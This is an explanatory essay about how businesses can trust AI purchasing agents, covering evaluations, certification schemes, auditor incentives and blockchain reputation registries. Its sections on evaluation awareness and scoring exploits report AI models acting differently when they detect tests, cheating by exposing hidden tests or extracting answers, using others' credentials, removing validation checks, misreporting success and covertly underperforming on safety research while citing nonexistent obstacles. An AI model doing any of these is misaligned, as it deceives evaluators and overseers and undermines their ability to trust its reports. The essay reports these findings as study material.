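Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well models can tell tests from real use, using 413 records of tests and 333 of real use. They gave each record to 12 models and asked up to five questions about whether it came from a test. They scored the models by AUROC, meaning the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their company's older ones. Because the researchers asked directly, the scores are closer to an upper limit than to what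 models notice unprompted. They also don't measure whether a model acts on what it notices.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares whether six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations during real use of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. All six did worse in the test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) puts the gap at 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points and reports that the models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

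A model's belief about the purpose of the test seems to have mattered more than whether it recognised the test. Models that correctly guessed they should respect warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. Those that thought they should resist malicious instructions succeeded 22.8% of the time, presumably because a genuine warning then looked like a trick. When Hsu and Arnesen, two researchers at OpenAI, told models only that they were in a test, the success rate didn't change significantly, but it rose substantially when they named the right purpose and fell substantially when they named the wrong one. They caution that the test only approximately matches real situations.

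A test can also make an agent look better than it is. In the LessWrong forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days, the comparison used one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

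Other results are just as mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which changing a model's awareness of being tested changed its safety-related behaviour, but also one in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had little or no effect on its answers. Testers also can't rely on such remarks to tell whether a model has noticed a test, because it may recognise one without mentioning it.

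Anthropic looks inside its models for signs that they recognise a test. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, it found such signs and could connect them to a choice the model made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company doesn't estimate how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers can't correct the test results for the model's awareness. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

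This is a serious problem for anyone testing whether an agent will cheat or ignore a warning. It may matter less for price comparisons, where the agent has no obvious reason to answer differently in a test, but these experiments didn't measure that. Ben can check for an effect by running the same tasks with and without telling the agent that they are a test. If the results differ, he shouldn't expect his test score to carry over to real work. If the results match, the agent may still have recognised the test both times.

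### Agents that exploit the scoring

An agent can also get a good score without doing the task. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested on the same agent software. In its intermediate submissions for one task, the model hid code that exposed the tests it would have to pass. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

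The result depended on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Excluding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that the estimate depended on most. METR instead used other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, and the long-term trend in AI progress to judge that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals.

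The same problem can arise in Ben's test. Say the agent gets 90 of 100 comparisons right honestly, 8 right by opening his answer file, and 2 wrong. Its failure rate is 2% if he counts the 8 as successes, 10% if he counts them as failures, and about 2.2% if he drops them. The 10% figure is the safest basis for a decision, because he won't have an answer file for real purchases. The agent might have solved some of the 8 honestly, but Ben has no evidence that it would have. He should therefore decide before the test how to count cheating, and afterward read a sample of the successful runs as well as the failures.

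### Realistic tasks and monitoring in use

One way to address both problems is to make the test resemble real work, but a realistic test can become outdated. Infobae reports that OpenAI warns newer models may detect that a setting is artificial even if earlier models did not. Even in a simulation built from real conversations, inconsistent answers from the simulated tools can reveal that it is a test.

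Ben can avoid simulated tools by mixing known-answer tasks into ordinary work. Once a day, he compares the offers for a real purchase himself before he looks at the agent's choice. The agent gets its usual kind of request and uses its usual tools, so it has few signs that it is being tested. But 299 comparisons, at one per working day, would take more than a year, and the vendor may well replace the model before then.

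Another reply is to look for faults deliberately. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes adversarial audits alongside fixed tests and monitoring. The auditors are agents with a large computing budget. According to Infobae, they found models that had used other people's credentials and removed validation checks that stood in their way. Such an audit can show that a fault exists, but not how often it would occur in Ben's work, because the auditor looks for bad cases.

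Monitoring the agent during real work avoids the problem that a test may differ from that work. Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* and found severe misreporting of success in around 2% of them. In one, an agent reported that it had converted a set of software tests, but it had deleted one it couldn't convert. Ben would need to check the agent's results as well as its reports. Monitoring also finds a mistake only after the agent has made it, so he needs to catch a wrong order before the supplier ships it.

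Monitors can miss poor work too. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes a report from OpenAI researchers who noticed that Astra was abandoning working solutions and reporting nonexistent obstacles when it worked on safety research. In most of these sessions, the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's automated monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment. The researchers then tested Astra on matched coding tasks. It met about 10% of the hidden requirements when the instructions presented a task as safety research, and about 16% when they presented it as work on AI capabilities. One researcher said they had no evidence that the underperformance was strategic, and suggested that the model found the tasks dubious but didn't want to refuse openly.

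## Relying on a certificate or an audit

The supplier can't run 299 tests on the purchasing agent, but a certifier could run them once and share the result. Certification is an independent body's signed judgement that an agent, or its maker, meets a stated standard. If a careful examination costs $30,000, no supplier would pay for one to protect a $1,200 order. If 1,000 suppliers rely on the same examination, it costs $30 per supplier.

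They also share its mistakes. If the certifier overlooks a fault, all 1,000 suppliers overlook it.

For now, relying parties have few outside examinations to share. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers the public documentation of 30 prominent agents. Only 4 had safety documents about the agent itself, and 23 had no published third-party test data. Some makers may have paid for tests and kept the results private, but that doesn't help a supplier decide whether to trust an agent. The index describes agents in 2025, so disclosure may have improved since.

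### Six questions about a certificate

Suppose the $1,200 order arrives with a badge that reads "certified AI agent". The supplier should ask six questions before it gives the badge any weight:

1. What did the certifier examine? It could be the company, the model, the agent as its maker sells it, or the agent as Ana's company has set it up. A certificate for the model doesn't cover the instructions or the tools.
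2. Which standard did it use? An agent can meet a strict privacy standard and still misread quantities.
3. Who did the examination? Anyone can copy a badge, so the supplier should check the certifier's signature or look the certificate up on the certifier's own list.
4. Who chose the examiner and paid for the work?
5. Which version did the certifier examine? If the certificate includes a measurement of the software, the supplier can compare it with the attested measurement of the agent that sent the order.
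6. When does the certificate lapse, and which changes end it sooner?

The first question rules out most existing schemes for this order because they examine how a company manages AI, not how its agent behaves.

### Schemes that examine a company's processes

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to run its AI. LRQA, a company that certifies to the standard, describes two audit visits in its *ISO 42001 Client Information Note*. The auditor reviews documents such as risk plans and internal audit records on the first visit, and checks on the second that the company does what they describe. A company could pass with an agent that misreads one stock list in a hundred, as long as the company has a working process for finding and handling such errors.

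Certifiers have their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which covers their impartiality, conflicts of interest, liability and financing (iTeh Standards, *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, 2025).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The duty applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied.

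The Act lists ten topics for the framework, but the developer chooses its own risk thresholds. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the audits as confirming that companies comply with their own standards. A developer could therefore get a clean report by following a weak framework. New York's legislature passed a similar audit requirement, but it was dropped from the law during negotiations in which the industry had heavy influence.

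Outsiders will still be able to read the Illinois audit reports, which developers must publish, with redactions, within 30 days. Each report must describe any material deviations, the auditor's method, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest. But the Act deals with harm far more serious than an agent ordering 400 boxes of paper instead of 40.

California passed two laws in September 2026. The first, SB 813, lets the state designate "independent verification organisations" to assess AI systems. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article posted by the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, says the law requires the state to certify organisations that can test frontier models by January 2028. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency only has to have its application rules and selection criteria ready by that date, and it has no deadline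 for designating anyone. Developers don't have to hire these organisations. The law defines audits as covering the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. The organisations must also show skill at assessing the risks of an AI system in operation, so they could test an agent's behaviour if a client asked them to.

The second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct such an audit without registering with the state, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). To register, an auditor pays a fee and submits business details, any certifications it holds and a description of its methods. Registration doesn't require an examination, and the state must declare that it isn't an endorsement. A supplier therefore shouldn't read "registered AI auditor" as a sign of quality.

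Citizen Portal reports that, at a hearing on an earlier draft, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature because AI auditing lacks objective standards. The enacted text partly allows for this by requiring auditors to follow recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". It also requires them to list what they didn't assess and where they lacked access. That list would be useful to a supplier, but the auditor has to give the report only to the company it audited, so the supplier would have to ask that company for a copy.

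The European Union's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a company sells a high-risk AI system. For most of the uses on the Act's list, such as screening job applicants, the provider does the assessment itself by checking its own quality system and technical documents against the Act. Outside bodies mainly assess some biometric systems and products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. The CE mark on a high-risk AI system will often mean only that its maker judged it to comply. These rules don't yet apply, and they wouldn't normally cover an agent that orders office supplies.

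### A scheme that tests the agent

AIUC-1 comes closer to what the supplier needs. It is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), and it applies to particular deployments. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by the first audit firm authorised to assess against it, describes four steps that usually take four to eight weeks:

1. AIUC compares the company's policies and technical safeguards with the standard and lists the gaps.
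2. AIUC helps the company close them.
3. AIUC attacks the agent in tests that look for made-up answers, prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe tool calls and harmful outputs.
4. An auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard.

Sensiba, another audit firm, adds that the auditor reviews production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent is tested with thousands of hostile prompts. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* states that the certificate is valid for 12 months, provided that the technical tests are repeated at least every three months. If the vendor replaces the model the day after a test, the supplier could rely on an untested agent for nearly three months.

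The tests concentrate on attacks and harmful behaviour. They would help against prompt injection, but the supplier learns less from them about honest mistakes, such as misread quantities. Schellman's account also includes no pass mark and no figure for how many applicants fail.

AIUC helps to close the gaps and then tests whether they are closed, which is a weakness. Schellman says it acts only as an independent assessor and never as an adviser, but that assurance covers only the audit, not AIUC's tests. AB 1405 bars a registered auditor from evaluating controls that it materially designed or implemented for the client. The rule covers only audits for compliance with state law, but the reason for it also applies to AIUC.

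| Scheme | What the examiner looks at | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company's management of AI | In use; three-year certificates with yearly visits |
| AIUC-1 | One agent's safeguards and its behaviour under attack | In use |
| EU conformity assessment | One high-risk system's documents and its maker's quality system | Not yet required; a substantial change to the system will call for a new assessment |
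| Illinois SB 315 | A large developer's compliance with the Act and its own framework | Yearly audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Controls and processes, and possibly the risks of a system in operation | Voluntary; criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Nothing directly, since it registers the auditors | Registration compulsory from 2029 |

### Who applies for the certificate

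Even when a certifier tests the right thing, the value of its certificate depends on the share of applicants that are good. Suppose a certifier passes 95% of good agents and 30% of bad ones, and 1,000 agents apply. If 80% of the applicants are good, 760 good agents and 60 bad ones pass, so 93% of certified agents are good. If only 40% are good, 380 good agents and 180 bad ones pass, and the figure falls to 68%. The certifier is equally accurate in both cases, but a certified agent from the second pool is less likely to be good than a randomly chosen applicant from the first, who has an 80% chance.

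A stricter certifier can make up for a bad pool:

| Share of applicants that are good | Certifier passes 30% of bad agents | Certifier passes 5% of bad agents |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 93% | 99% |
| 60% | 83% | 97% |
| 40% | 68% | 93% |

Repeated attempts have the opposite effect. If a bad agent has a 30% chance of passing each time and its maker may try three times, it has a 66% chance of passing at least once. In the pool where 40% of applicants are good, a certified agent is then about as likely to be bad as good. A maker gets the same advantage by applying to three equally lenient certifiers and showing only the favourable result. The supplier should therefore ask how many times the agent was examined, as well as whether it passed.

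A certified agent can even be more likely to be bad than an uncertified one. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 agents on a marketplace are good. Only 20% of the makers of good agents apply for a certificate, because they already have satisfied customers, while 80% of the makers of bad agents apply because they need one more. The lenient certifier passes 171 good agents and 24 bad ones, so 12% of the certified agents are bad, compared with 9% of the 805 agents without a certificate.

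Website privacy seals seem to have attracted less trustworthy sites. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results*, Edelman (2011) compared sites certified by TRUSTe, a company that certified privacy practices, with other popular sites. He used data from SiteAdvisor, whose robots gave sites fresh email addresses to see how much spam arrived and checked their downloads for unwanted software. By this measure, 5.4% of the certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. A stricter seal from the Better Business Bureau didn't show the same pattern.

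SiteAdvisor measured something different from what TRUSTe certified. A site could state in its privacy policy that it would send a lot of email, and then do so. But visitors probably took the seal to mean that a site was safe, and sites with the seal were less likely to be safe than sites without it.

TRUSTe also failed on the sixth question. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had told the public it rechecked every certified company each year, but had skipped the check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. A supplier that looked only at the seal could not have known whether TRUSTe had done the yearly check.

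### When the examined company pays

In most of these schemes, the company being examined chooses and pays the examiner. Illinois forbids payment that depends on the result, as does California's SB 813. But even with a fixed fee, an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to please the client, and in Illinois a developer that dislikes one auditor's report can choose a different auditor for the next.

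There is experimental evidence on how much this matters. In Gujarat, an industrial state in India, many polluting plants had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's environmental regulator on a two-year trial with 473 plants, which they report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. About half of the plants, chosen at random, went on hiring and paying their own auditors. The other half had a new system:

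- Each plant got an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- A separate team repeated some of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in their smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard. The plants they audited also polluted about 0.21 standard deviations less, presumably because they could no longer count on a clean report.

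The trial tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Measuring smoke again is also easier than determining whether an agent is reliable. Still, false reports were so common, and fell so sharply, that auditor incentives are hard to dismiss as minor.

An agent marketplace could copy the system. Makers would pay into a fund, the marketplace would choose a certifier at random, and a second certifier would repeat one examination in ten. This requires several certifiers with the right skills, and there might not be enough of them for a specialised agent. The marketplace would also have to want strict results, even though it may earn a commission on every agent it lists. None of the AI laws described here requires payment through a central fund or random assignment of certifiers.

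California's legislators weakened another safeguard while drafting AB 1405. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. According to CalMatters, the enacted version lets them take such a job as soon as the audit ends, though they may not seek or accept one while working on it.

### When someone breaks into the certifier

An honest certifier can fail too. Web browsers accepted certificates from DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. In the summer of 2011, an intruder used its systems to issue at least 531 false certificates, including one for Google's websites. With that certificate, an attacker could pose as Google and read people's email. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, counted about 300,000 network addresses, nearly all in Iran, whose users had probably been exposed.

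DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July but didn't warn the public. The false Google certificate only stopped working at the end of August, after a user in Iran asked on a help forum about a browser warning. DigiNotar had passed outside audits, but Fox-IT found outdated software and servers without antivirus protection. Browser makers then stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company was bankrupt within a month of the news.

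DigiNotar had no connection with Google, but browsers accepted a certificate for any website from any authority on their lists. A supplier that accepts any of 100 certifiers would have the same problem. If each certifier has a 1% chance of a serious breach in a given year, and breaches are independent, the chance of at least one that year is 63%. The supplier can reduce that risk by accepting only the few certifiers it has reason to trust.

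Browser makers responded over the following years by requiring certificate authorities to enter their certificates in public logs, which are designed so that nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. In September 2015, Google found a certificate for its own domain in these logs. The certificate authority Symantec had issued it during internal testing without Google's knowledge. Google noticed it within days, while the false DigiNotar certificate had gone undetected for weeks.

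Logs work well for key certificates because the owner of a name knows which certificates it asked for. A log of agent certificates would likewise let a certifier spot any that a thief issued in its name. It wouldn't expose a certifier that passed a bad agent on purpose, because the entry would look like any other. A log could do more if certifiers had to record each examination before it began. The supplier could then see that an agent had failed twice before passing, or that its maker had abandoned an examination halfway.

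### Evaluations that others can repeat

Someone has to check certifiers' work to catch those that pass bad agents. Mittal proposes that certifiers publish what others need to repeat a test, including the tasks, the random settings and a signed record of the results. The certifier would then mainly vouch for the record of the test, rather than judge the agent.

Repeating only some of a certifier's tests can be enough to catch invented results. If a certifier invented 10 of the 100 results it reported, a random sample of 20 has about a 90% chance of including at least one of them. Since an agent's answers vary between runs, the checker should repeat a suspicious task several times before accusing the certifier. The checker also needs access to the version the certifier tested, which the maker may have replaced by then.

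Publishing the tasks lets makers train their agents on them. The certifier could keep the tasks secret until the certificate expires, but then nobody outside the certifier could check the certificate while suppliers were relying on it. A better compromise is to give the secret tasks to a second certifier that the maker doesn't choose.

Some examinations are too expensive for most outsiders to repeat. METR's investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used about $400,000 in API credits, according to the article on the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney page. OpenAI provided the credits for free. METR did the work with a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Few other evaluators could check such an investigation without similar help from the company being investigated.

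Repeating a test can't reveal a biased choice of tasks. If the certifier left out foreign-currency invoices because the agent handles them badly, everyone who repeats the test will get the same good score. The supplier has to read the list of tasks to notice what is missing.

### Bonds and liability

Mittal also suggests that certifiers post a bond, which goes to a party harmed by relying on the certificate if a repeated test shows that the certifier inflated its result. Suppose a certifier earns $10,000 for passing a bad agent and checkers expose one such case in five. Passing bad agents then loses money on average only if the bond exceeds $50,000 per certificate. If one $50,000 bond covers 40 certificates, the certifier could collect $400,000 for passing 40 bad agents and lose at most $50,000. The supplier should therefore ask how many certificates share the bond. A large bond keeps small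 certifiers out of the market, which would make random assignment harder.

Courts could impose a similar cost, but they are slow and hard to predict. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved the quality system of PIP, a French breast implant maker that secretly used industrial silicone. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that such a certifier has no general duty to inspect products or make unannounced visits, though it must act if it sees signs of a problem. The court left liability to national law. Germany's highest civil court rejected a patient's claim, but French appeal courts later held TÜV Rheinland liable to other patients.

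A supplier that relied on a bad certificate could face the same uncertainty, usually over a much smaller sum. It has no contract with the certifier, and a lawsuit over $1,200 of paper would cost more than the paper. An insurer that has to pay for an agent's mistakes has a more direct reason than a certifier to examine the agent strictly.

According to GovBuddy, under SB 813 a court may treat an audit as relevant, but not as conclusive, when someone sues over harm from an AI system. Ana's company therefore couldn't defeat such a claim just by producing a clean report.

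### Does certification only move the trust?

A sceptic might object that the supplier now has to trust both a certifier and whoever checks the certifier.

Mittal replies that the supplier never has to depend on certification, because if it stops trusting a certifier, it can go back to testing agents itself, which is slower and more expensive. That works for Ben, who can test a price-comparison agent on last year's purchases. It helps the supplier less, and the supplier would have to rely on limits such as payment in advance. Mittal also concedes that a dishonest maker and certifier can profit together until their customers notice, and that the relying party must still take an authority's word when a test is too expensive to repeat.

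Trust in a certifier is easier to check than trust in an agent, because there are far fewer certifiers than agents. Suppose a supplier receives a first order from each of 50 agents, all approved by the same certifier as getting at least 99% of orders right. The supplier has no history with any of these agents, but their orders together give it a history with the certifier. If 3 of the 50 orders are wrong, the supplier should start to doubt the certificates, because agents that good would produce 3 or more errors only about 1.4% of the time.

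This only works if the supplier finds out which orders were mistakes, and some companies will pay for unwanted goods without complaining. It also requires a steady flow of new customers. A supplier that sees two or three certified strangers a year would need to combine its results with those of other businesses.

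## Relying on ratings from other users

Businesses that each see only a few strangers' agents a year can pool their results by rating the agents publicly. An agent's reputation is a public summary of what others report about its past conduct. When Ben gets a recommendation from his colleague Ana, he can judge how careful she is because he knows her, but the supplier may be reading reports from hundreds of people it knows nothing about.

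*Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) describes how reputation informs the next customer and punishes bad conduct, because a badly rated party loses business. On eBay, sellers with good histories can charge more, and Uber can remove drivers whose ratings fall below a threshold. A seller therefore has a reason to treat a buyer well even if they will never deal with each other again.

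### What ratings need in order to work

Hu and colleagues list eight conditions for relying on ratings. The rated party has to keep the same identity, behave consistently and have further dealings in which its record matters. Other people have to see what it did and remember it. The party has to care about losing business, and others have to learn from what happens to it. Getting a new identity also has to be expensive.

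A model by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, which Hu and colleagues cite, gives how likely others must be to know a party's record for cooperation to last. In the model, people help strangers because those with a good reputation later get help from others. They keep doing so only if q > c/b, where q is the chance of knowing a stranger's reputation, c is the cost of helping and b is the benefit to the person helped. If helping costs $10 and is worth $50 to the person helped, people have to know the reputations of more than one in five of the strangers they meet.

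New identities have to be expensive, or a cheat can abandon a bad record and start again. Suppose a company orders $1,200 of goods on credit, never pays, and returns under a new name that costs $5. It gains $1,195 each time. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick proved that when new names are free, no arrangement does better than one in which newcomers have to accept worse treatment at first. For example, suppliers could make every newcomer pay in advance for its first 25 orders and deny it a $50 discount on each. A new name would then cost another $1,250 before anyone could use it to cheat. But Ana's company would also lose $1,250 when it started trading, although it had done nothing wrong.

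When names are easy to create, one party can also run many of them at once, called Sybil identities, and use them to invent ratings. John Douceur showed that this attack is always possible unless a central authority limits how many identities each party can have.

Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman later proved that no useful reputation formula can resist Sybil identities if it treats all participants alike. An attacker can use invented identities to copy the whole network of ratings, putting its own agent in the position that the highest-scoring agent holds in the original. A formula that uses only the pattern of ratings must give both agents the same score. A formula can avoid this only by treating some participants differently, for example by starting from businesses that the supplier already trusts.

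### ERC-8004's three registries

The largest public experiment with agent ratings runs on blockchains, which are public records that many computers maintain together so that no single operator controls them. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed a standard for finding and rating agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. The standard's authors come from the Ethereum Foundation, MetaMask, Coinbase and Google, according to Biometric Update's *No trust required with 8004, a new Ethereum protocol for trustless agents*. It went live in January 2026 and has three parts:

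- The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token. The token points to a file that describes the agent and lists the services it offers. The owner can transfer the token, so a buyer could acquire an agent's good ratings along with its number.
- The reputation registry stores ratings. A reviewer submits a number and up to two labels for what it measures, such as "uptime", and can link to a file with proof of payment. Nobody can rate an agent from an account that owns or manages it, but any other account can.
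- The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. A validator might repeat the job or check evidence from protected hardware, and then record a verdict.

A pre-launch draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* let an account rate an agent only with the agent's signed permission. The draft acknowledged that fake identities could still inflate scores. The version now in use doesn't require permission.

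The validation registry would be the most useful part for a supplier, but it is unclear whether it has launched outside test networks, where the coins have no value. On 26 April, Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) listed it as running only on those networks. 0G Labs (2026) reports that when its blockchain joined the official list of contracts in June, the entry covered only identity and reputation. The registry would also need validators that suppliers can trust. *ERC-8294*, a draft extension, proposes networks of validators because someone could bribe a single one.

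### What the ratings look like in practice

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on the blockchains Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the launch until 13 May 2026. They also collected the linked files, the fees and some of the payments between agents.

Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybil identities by tracing each reviewer's first coins back to their source, since a new account needs coins to pay fees and someone usually has to send it the first ones. They flagged reviewers who shared a source, but ignored coins that came from automated contracts.

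| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no rating left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
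| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registrations were empty or incomplete. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a file. Xiong and colleagues call the listed services "live" in their summary, but they counted every service named in a valid file, whether or not it responded. The share of working agents may therefore be lower. ASPERN, a company that monitors agent-run investment funds, says on its website that it contacted 2,579 agent hosts and only 683 responded.

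The Sybil figures are less certain than their precision suggests, because accounts that get coins from the same source don't necessarily have the same owner. A company might fund its customers' accounts, and people who buy coins on the same exchange may receive them from the same address. The method also misses anyone who funds each fake account separately. But the flagged reviewers in the largest groups went through many agents in turn and reused the same scores and labels, which looks more like a program than customers.

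On BNB Smart Chain, the 45 reviewers flagged as suspicious wrote nearly all the ratings, so most rated agents had no ratings left once Xiong and colleagues removed theirs. On Ethereum, flagged reviewers wrote less than half of the ratings, and most rated agents kept at least one. Among the Ethereum agents that had both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ones had raised the median agent's score by 11 points. On BNB Smart Chain, they had lowered it by 9.1 points.

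The ratings also rarely came with evidence that the reviewer had used the agent. Between 98.7% and 100% of them had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On the Base blockchain, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the kind of payment used by x402, a common payment system for agents.

Even real ratings are hard to average, because the registry doesn't set a scale. On Ethereum, some people who used the label "review" rated agents out of 5 and others out of 100, so a perfect 5 would lower an average of 90. On Base, some reviewers used the rating field to record an agent's revenue.

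The lack of a scale also makes the average easy to manipulate. Suppose an agent has 20 ratings with an average of 60, and its owner wants 90. One rating of 690 is enough, because (20 × 60 + 690) / 21 = 90. If the registry capped ratings at 100, the owner would need 60 ratings of 100, which would cost about 16 cents on Base. Most agents have far fewer than 20 ratings, and even with a cap, one more rating of 100 would raise the median agent's average to 90.

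ERC-8004's designers never presented the raw average rating as reliable. They expected outside services to work out which reviewers deserve attention, but Xiong and colleagues found that these services don't exist yet. Their study covers only the first few months. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that registrations in blockchain markets for agents had passed 550,000 by October, so the proportions may have changed.

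### The case against agent reputations

Suppose someone removed every fake rating. Hu and colleagues argue that the remaining ones would still be worthless, because a language-model agent isn't the kind of thing that can have a reputation. They give four reasons:

- Its parts change, while its name and its ratings stay the same. A developer raised a similar concern in the discussion thread for *ERC-8004*, where he pointed out that an agent's registered identity doesn't include its model.
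- Its persona shifts. The character that an agent presents depends on its instructions, and it can drift during an ordinary conversation. In one experiment they cite, assigning a model a different persona made its output up to six times as toxic.
- Its memory is detachable. If someone tells an agent that it has been punished, it may express regret and promise to improve, but the lesson disappears when its context resets.
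- Anyone who runs it can copy it. The owner of a punished agent can start an identical one under a new name within seconds. Someone else might imitate a well-rated agent, alter the copy and benefit from the resemblance.

Speed makes ratings easier to exploit, because an agent could do thousands of small jobs honestly in a few hours and then use its score to cheat on one large job. Hu and colleagues therefore consider ratings of agents misleading, rather than just imprecise. They compare such a rating to a credit score for a person with dissociative identity disorder, where the score belongs to one name but different identities may act under it. They prefer controls that limit and monitor an agent while it works.

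Ratings from other users can help people choose an AI agent even if they don't affect how it behaves. An agent with a fixed model doesn't learn from a bad rating, and nothing suggests that it minds getting one, so ratings are weak as punishment. But users can still learn from them how well the agent has worked for others, just as buyers learn from reviews of a toaster.

Hu and colleagues answer this kind of objection by noting that a manufacturer is liable for defects and that its products don't change without notice after the sale. That is a fair reply, but it makes the dispute about whether someone is accountable for the agent and whether the agent stays the same, and an agent can meet both conditions.

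They also reply to people who expect the problem to fade as models become more stable. They say better training may steady an agent's persona, but its owner can still copy the agent or replace its parts. Models that keep learning would remember more, but their behaviour would also keep changing. Both points are right, though they don't show that past behaviour predicts nothing. Even after the switch to GPT-5 Mini that Yu and colleagues measured, an older record would have been some guide to the agent's behaviour.

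They respond to the objection that human identity is fluid too by saying that nobody can copy a person, reset them or secretly put someone else in their place. This shows that an agent shouldn't be treated like a person, but the supplier can rate something else instead.

### Rating the operator

The supplier could rate the operator, meaning whoever runs the agent. For the $1,200 order, that is Ana's company. The company keeps its identity when the model changes. It also loses money if suppliers stop giving it credit, so it has a reason to supervise the agent and correct mistakes.

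Critics say that corporations have reputations without having bodies. Hu and colleagues answer that a corporation's reputation rests on the people behind it, such as shareholders who lose money and executives who may face prosecution. But Ana's company has people behind it too, so this answer supports rating the company.

The other objection is that people can hold the operator accountable instead. They accept that this works for today's services, whose operators are identifiable. But they expect it to fail when a long chain of agents separates the responsible person from the act, and to fail completely when an agent has no owner, such as one that keeps running after its owner abandons it or one that controls its own money. They believe agents are moving in this direction.

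A supplier can refuse credit to an agent with no identifiable operator. If the order comes from a registered company, the supplier can mostly rely on the company's record, but this has two weaknesses. Registering a new company is cheap in many places, so a new company's clean record is weak evidence. A good record also shows mainly that a company pays and fixes problems, and the agent it installed last week may still misread quantities.

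### Rating one configuration

To learn how accurate the agent is, the supplier needs ratings of one fixed configuration. Each rating would include the attested measurement of the software, and a changed measurement would start a new record. Hu and colleagues propose a similar scheme, which links an agent's identity to its configuration and resets its reputation after any change.

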